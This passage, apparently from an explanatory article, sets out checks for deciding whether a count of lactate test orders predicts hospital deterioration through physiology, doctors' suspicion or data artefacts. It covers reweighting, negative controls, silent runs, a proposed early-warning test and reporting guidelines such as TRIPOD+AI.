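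All three explanations can be partly true. The table shows what result a developer should expect from each check if one explanation accounts for most of the signal.

| Check | Physiology | Clinicians' judgment | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the tests | Most repeats follow a high result | Many repeats follow a normal result or a note of concern | Tests cluster by ward, analyser or software version |
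| Rebuild the record | Count still predicts | Count still predicts | Count may predict less well |
| Compare with orders alone | Count adds little once the model has the lactate results | Count still adds something | Ward or analyser predicts as well as the count |
| Alter the testing rate | Little loss if the model has the results | Loss when testing becomes routine | Loss when testing becomes routine |
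| Other hospitals and periods | Results predict everywhere | Count predicts less under a testing protocol | Link changes with equipment or software |
| Negative controls | Orders without a result predict little | Orders without a result predict about as well as others | Analyser's serial number predicts |
| Change testing at random | Lactate level explains the risk | Doctors' wish to test explains the risk | Neither explains the count's old link with risk |
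| Run silently | Live counts match the training data | Live counts match the training data | Live counts may differ |

Two further steps, stating the model's purpose and running a trial, have no row because they don't separate the three explanations.

### 1. State the use and the moment of use

The developer first writes down who will see the prediction, when they will see it, and what they will do with it. This takes an hour or two and can end the investigation.

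A manager assigning nurses at 7 a.m. can use the test count regardless of why doctors ordered the tests. But if the hospital wants a warning before anyone suspects trouble, and its doctors test only when they already suspect it, the count is no more useful than the culture order in the sepsis example.

### 2. Trace how each test came to exist

Next, the developer selects perhaps 100 patients with three or more tests and finds out who or what triggered each test. Laboratory staff will know whether an analyser reports lactate automatically and whether the software stores a corrected result as a second test. Nurses will know whether a protocol requires repeat tests.

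The dataset can't answer these questions, however large it is. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Prediction Is Not Detection* with two mechanisms that produce identical data. The same argument applies to lactate tests. Doctors in one hospital might recognise every patient who is getting worse and order a test for each of them, while in another hospital an automatic rule orders tests for the same patients regardless of doctors' opinions. The two hospitals would have identical records, and the models trained on those records would be identical too. Only outside information, such as the text of the rule or a doctor's timed note of concern, can distinguish the two hospitals.

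Stated reasons are incomplete, too. A doctor who selects "sepsis protocol" from a menu may have started the protocol because the patient looked ill.

### 3. Rebuild what was visible at that moment

Research databases usually hold the final version of a record. Suppose a nurse takes blood from a patient at 10 p.m., 2 a.m. and 6.40 a.m., and the last result appears at 7.25 a.m. A model making a prediction at 7 a.m. can use the fact that three samples were taken, but it has only two results. An extract made months later contains all three results. It may also omit an order that was in the record at 7 a.m. but that someone cancelled at 8 a.m.

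For every test, the developer needs to know when staff took the sample, when the laboratory produced the result, and when the result became visible on the ward. Yang and colleagues recommend saving the record as it stood at the moment of prediction, because developers can't always work out from the final values what staff saw at the time. A hospital that hasn't kept earlier versions can only approximate that record.

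If the count predicts much less well afterwards, part of the signal came from how someone built the dataset. If it predicts equally well, the count was available in time but may still reflect a doctor's suspicion. Even a frozen record can lag behind changes in the patient's condition. Creatinine, for example, can take hours or days to rise after the kidneys' filtration falls.

### 4. Compare with a model that has only the orders

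The developer starts with an orders-only model trained on the same patients, then adds each patient's latest lactate level, highest level and number of hours above normal. If the order count no longer improves the predictions, it was probably a summary of those results. If it still improves them, it contains other information, which could be a doctor's worry or just which ward the patient was in. Adding the ward and the analyser as inputs helps to distinguish between these two.

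Like an ablation, this comparison doesn't reveal how far the hospital's existing model relies on the count.

### 5. Change the testing rate and keep the patients the same

The quickest way to check whether the model relies on the number of tests is to copy a patient's record, change that number from one to four and run the model again. If the predicted risk jumps, the model relies on it. But a record with four tests and one result may be as unrealistic as the records that shuffling creates.

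Reweighting real patients avoids this problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients deteriorated. Of these, 60 had at least three lactate tests, as did 90 of the 900 who stayed well. To imitate a hospital that gives this many tests to 30% of the patients who stay well, instead of 10%, the developer counts each of the 90 as three patients and each of the other 810 as seven-ninths of a patient. The weighted number of patients who stayed well is still 900, but 270 of them had at least three tests. The risk among patients with at least three tests falls from 40% (60 of 150) to 18% (60 of 330). The AUROC of a model that uses only whether a patient had at least three tests falls from 0.75 to 0.65.

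Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, developed a way to search for the most damaging change of this kind. They split the data into three parts:

P(Z) × P(W | Z) × P(V | W, Z)

Z is what should stay the same, such as patients' ages and whether they have the disease. W is whether staff ordered the test, and V is everything else. The method changes only the middle term, which describes how doctors order tests for a given type of patient. It looks for the fraction 1 − α of patients on whom the model does worst:

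worst-case loss = max over h of E[h(W, Z) μ(W, Z)] / (1 − α), where E[h(W, Z) | Z] = 1 − α

Here h is the chance of selecting a patient, and μ is the model's average error for patients with the same W and Z. The condition on the right keeps the mix of patients unchanged. Without it, the search could pick older or sicker people, and we would learn little about test ordering.

One study used worst-case patient groups to test a sepsis model trained on data from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, where staff ordered laboratory tests for 11% of patients. A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but tested 23% of them. The worst-case group with that testing rate contained 39% of the first hospital's patients, and the model's accuracy in this group was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital. Doubling the testing rate reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy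 fell further as the link between testing and sepsis weakened, so the model would do worst in hospitals that test widely rather than selectively.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one comparison between two related hospitals. Even a poor model can have high accuracy when only 2.1% of patients have sepsis, because predicting that nobody has it would be right about 98% of the time at any testing rate. A developer should repeat the analysis, measuring calibration and the share of cases missed. The method also holds disease status fixed, but a hospital that tests more people may diagnose more sepsis.

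A search for the change that would most harm a model's performance should be limited to realistic changes. In an example from *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022), the worst possible change is for doctors to test every healthy patient and no sick ones, which no hospital would do. Reweighting also can't create situations that are absent from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that emergency department records can't be used to assess how a model would perform in intensive care.

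A drop in performance at this step means that the model depends on ordering habits, but it doesn't show whether those habits came from doctors' worry or from an analyser's settings.

### 6. Test where doctors order differently

Developers should test the lactate count at hospitals with different ordering habits, rather than at whichever other hospital will share its data, as they often do. For example, they could choose one hospital where doctors order lactate as they see fit and another where a protocol requires it at fixed hours for every suspected infection. They should analyse each hospital separately, because in pooled data the count can help identify the hospital.

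Comparing a hospital's data from before and after a change in testing practice can also help check whether a signal reflects a clinical mechanism. If the laboratory began reporting lactate with every blood gas on 1 March, the average number of lactate results per patient would jump that day, although the patients were much the same. If that number predicted well in February but poorly in April, its predictive value depended on how staff ordered or recorded tests.

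Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their testing habits, so the developer should compare patients of similar age, diagnosis and lactate level. Consistent results across hospitals are informative only if the hospitals' testing habits differ. For example, if a signal predicts well at ten hospitals that test only when doctors suspect a problem, that is weak evidence that it will predict well at one that tests everyone.

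If the count fails, the developer can delete it and retrain the model, or keep it during training and hold it at a fixed value when making predictions, much as Caruana's team could set the asthma term to zero. With the second option, the count may account for some of the hospital's habits that would otherwise distort the weights on blood pressure and other inputs. Neither option is reliably better, so both are worth testing at the other hospitals.

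### 7. Use negative controls

A negative control is an outcome or input that the proposed mechanism can't affect but a rival explanation could. Epidemiologists use such controls to detect bias that they can't measure directly. The coin-flip alert in the TREWS dispute was a negative control. It could not have saved anyone, so its apparent benefit showed that the comparison was biased.

For the lactate count, one suitable outcome is a newly recorded thyroid nodule, a usually harmless lump in the neck that doctors often find by chance on a scan. A shortage of oxygen can't produce a nodule in two days, but patients whose doctors order more tests of every kind are more likely to have a scan that shows one. If the count predicts nodules among patients with the same lactate level and vital signs, it at least partly measures how intensively doctors are investigating.

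Rejected blood samples are a good control for testing why a count of lactate orders is predictive. Laboratories sometimes discard a patient's first sample because the tube is underfilled or the blood cells have burst, so nobody learns the lactate level from it. If the count is predictive because it reflects high lactate results, an order whose sample was rejected should add little information beyond the patient's vital signs. If the count is predictive because doctors order the test when they are worried, that order should be about as informative as any other.

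The analyser's serial number is a control for artefacts. It has no effect on a patient's circulation, so if it predicts deterioration among otherwise similar patients, the data contain information about where or how staff ran the test.

No control is perfect. Rejected blood samples, for example, may partly reflect physiology, because blood may be harder to draw from a patient in shock. A control may also show no association because it is too rare to reveal a bias or because the bias doesn't affect it. Developers should choose their controls before looking at the data, because a hospital record contains hundreds of possible controls and some will look reassuring by chance.

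### 8. Find or create changes in testing

Better evidence comes from changes in testing that are unrelated to the patients. An analyser may break down, or a supplier may run out of cartridges. Some triage shifts test more than others, as in the study of missed heart attacks. The developer can then check whether patients with the same vital signs and the same count have the same risk when the reason for testing differs.

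A common weakness of these natural experiments is that other things often change too. A hospital that introduces a lactate protocol usually trains its staff to treat sepsis at the same time.

The hospital could separate the effects of lactate level and the doctor's judgment more cleanly by picking weeks at random in which a ward measures every patient's lactate every six hours. Before each sample, the doctor would record whether they would have ordered it anyway. Every patient would then have four tests a day, so the number of tests would no longer vary, and the lactate level and the doctor's judgment would be recorded separately. If high lactate predicts deterioration even in patients whom the doctor would not have tested, the level itself is informative. The doctor's judgment is also informative if wanting to test predicts deterioration among patients with the same lactate level.

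Such a study costs money, requires blood samples, and needs ethical approval. It also can't establish that lactate harms patients. If fewer patients died in the weeks of routine testing, the benefit would come from everything doctors did in response to the results, and lowering lactate by some other means might not help.

### 9. Run the model silently

In a silent run, the model scores live patients but staff don't see the scores. The developer compares each live count with the count that later appears in the research extract for the same patient and hour. Any difference means the model learned from data it will not have in use. A silent run can also uncover faults that appear only on the ward, such as BEACON's risk scores falling as lactate results aged.

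Running the model silently, so that staff don't see its scores, also gives more trustworthy timing. When staff see alerts, an alert can prompt the order that the developer uses to date the doctor's suspicion. Silent scores can't prompt orders, but because staff don't see them, they also can't show whether alerts would help anyone.

### A proposed test of early warning

If the hospital wants its model to detect trouble before staff do, it needs a more demanding test. Yang and colleagues propose one that separates when a change in the patient's condition became recognisable, when staff began to recognise it, and when someone recorded the event. They point out that discarding predictions made after the first order, as Kamran's team did, doesn't remove earlier signs that staff suspected a problem or correct for an outcome whose recorded time depends on what doctors did.

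The procedure starts with the choice of a recognition proxy, which researchers must make before they see the results.

| Type of proxy | Example after surgery | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | A ward-round note to watch the drain | Staff write such notes inconsistently and sometimes late |
| Investigation | An unscheduled scan or test of drain fluid | May follow a routine protocol |
| Treatment | Antibiotics, drainage or another operation | Usually comes late |
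| Documentation | A complication grade or diagnosis code | Staff assign it afterwards, knowing the outcome |

Researchers then need an independent judgment of when the patient's condition changed. The paper's example is a patient on the third morning after a pancreatoduodenectomy, an operation that removes the head of the pancreas and part of the small intestine. A feared complication is a fistula, a leak of digestive fluid. A clinician who was not involved reviews the record exactly as it stood at 6 a.m., with the vital signs, the volume and appearance of the drain fluid, and any laboratory results available by then. The reviewer judges whether a meaningful departure from the expected recovery was recognisable at that point, and states how confident they are.

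The reviewer doesn't know whether anyone later diagnosed a fistula. Researchers mix the record with similar ones from patients who had no complications, so its inclusion doesn't reveal the outcome. They define the expected recovery in advance, without reference to how this patient did. A departure from that recovery counts even if it later resolves, because the reviewer is judging what a clinician could have recognised at 6 a.m.

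Several reviewers do this for each of a series of fixed times. No reviewer should see the same patient at two times, because the later record would reveal what happened next. Researchers also set a rule in advance for combining the answers, such as requiring a majority of reviewers to be sufficiently confident and to cite two sources of evidence. The change became recognisable between t_L, the last time at which the answers fall short of the rule, and t_U, the first time at which they meet it.

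Three tests follow, and failing one makes the later ones meaningless. First, the reviewers' judgments must be a credible standard, which depends partly on how well they agree. Second, the model's scores must match those judgments across all the patients and times, with good calibration and a tolerable number of false alarms per day. The third test concerns timing. An alert at time t_AI counts as a validated early warning only if

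t_U < t_AI < t_r

where t_r is the time of the recognition proxy. The warning time is then t_r − t_AI.

Suppose the reviewers see no departure at midnight but agree on one at 6 a.m. The surgeon writes a note to watch the drain at 8 a.m., orders an unscheduled test of the fluid at 2 p.m. and starts antibiotics at 5 p.m. The model's alert comes at 9 a.m., five hours before the fluid test and eight hours before the antibiotics, but an hour after the note. Yang and colleagues therefore require researchers to repeat the timing test with at least one earlier and one later proxy. The status of an alert at 3 a.m. would be uncertain, because the departure might not yet have been recognisable.

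An alert at 10 p.m. the previous evening would count as a prediction, not a detection. The procedure is least suited to signals that physicians would not use, because its standard is what clinicians can recognise in the record. No reviewer would have marked the slurred ECG as a departure before the network's results drew attention to it. A model that relied on such a sign would get no credit for it under this procedure, however real the danger. Such signals need to be compared with later deaths or other outcomes instead.

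The reviewers are also not fully independent of the treating doctors. A reviewer who sees three lactate tests overnight can guess that somebody was worried, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the standard may use observations made because clinicians were concerned. Researchers could measure the effect of seeing the orders by having a second group of reviewers judge the same records with the orders hidden.

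The procedure is a proposal, and the paper contains no patient data. The paper acknowledges that the reviews are a lot of work but doesn't estimate how much. With 300 patients, eight time points and three reviewers for each, there would be 7,200 reviews, which would take 1,200 hours of clinicians' time at ten minutes each. If no reviewer may see the same patient twice, the study needs at least 24 reviewers. Researchers can save some of this time by reviewing a larger share of the patients with complications than of the others, as long as they correct for the imbalance when they calculate calibration and false alarms.

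### 10. Run a trial on patient outcomes

A cluster-randomised trial can show whether the model as a whole helps patients. To learn whether the lactate count contributes to the benefit, the hospital would need a third group whose caregivers use a version of the model without that input. The two versions would probably give similar advice for most patients, so the trial would have to be very large to detect a difference. Few hospitals would pay for that, which is one reason to examine individual inputs before the trial.

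A trial's result applies to the conditions under which the trial took place. If the benefit depended on doctors choosing which patients to test, it could disappear when the hospital adopts a testing protocol. The hospital should keep monitoring test orders and the model's calibration after the trial ends.

### Three verdicts and the uses they support

Evidence that a signal predicts an outcome doesn't establish that the signal is stable, and even a stable signal may not mark a cause that doctors can act on.

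The lactate count is predictive if it improves the ranking or calibration of predictions for new patients in the same hospital, using only information available at the time. It is stable if that improvement persists when testing habits change, which the altered-testing and cross-hospital checks are designed to test. The third verdict concerns a clinical mechanism behind the count that doctors can treat, such as poor circulation. Establishing whether treatment helps patients with high counts requires a randomised trial or a convincing natural experiment.

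| Use | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Assigning nurses in the hospital where the model learned | The signal predicts, and the hospital checks regularly that it still does |
| Using the model in other hospitals, or adjusting their death rates for risk | The signal predicts and is stable |
| Warning doctors about patients they have not noticed | The signal predicts before the recognition proxy and is stable, and responding to alerts helps patients |
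| Choosing a treatment | The signal marks a cause that the treatment acts on, or a trial shows that treating patients according to the signal helps them |

The last row allows for treatments that work for reasons nobody yet knows, as aspirin once did.

### What reporting guidelines cover

Two general guidelines already call for some of this information. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report, including the model's intended purpose and users, the treatments that patients received, how and when researchers measured each input, how they handled missing data, and how the development and test data differed. The paper should also explain what to do when an input is unavailable in use. The checklist covers only reporting, and Collins and colleagues state that it is not a tool for judging quality.

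*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for assessing prediction models, with 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers evaluated it. Assessors check whether the inputs were available at the intended time of use, whether they were measured in a similar way for everyone, and whether the outcome was determined without using them. The last check can help assessors find a sepsis label that depends on lactate when lactate is also an input.

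The count of lactate tests could still satisfy both guidelines. A developer can define it precisely, prove that it was available at 7 a.m. and predict an outcome that doesn't involve lactate. Neither guideline has an item on why staff ordered the tests or whether they already suspected that the patient was deteriorating. The item on differences between datasets would reveal a change in the average count, but doctors' reasons for testing can change while the average stays the same.

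Moons and colleagues describe their questions as a minimum, to which users can add. For early-warning models, Yang and colleagues offer an 18-item checklist that includes the choice of recognition proxy, agreement between reviewers, and the proportion of recognised events with no demonstrable interval for an early warning. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) describes a tool for scoring how completely papers follow the general checklist, but a high score is only evidence of full reporting, not of a sound signal.

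Authors could provide much of the missing information in a few sentences for each care-process input. For the lactate count, they would report what triggers a test at each hospital, how often staff repeat the test after a normal result, and how well the model performs before staff order the first test.
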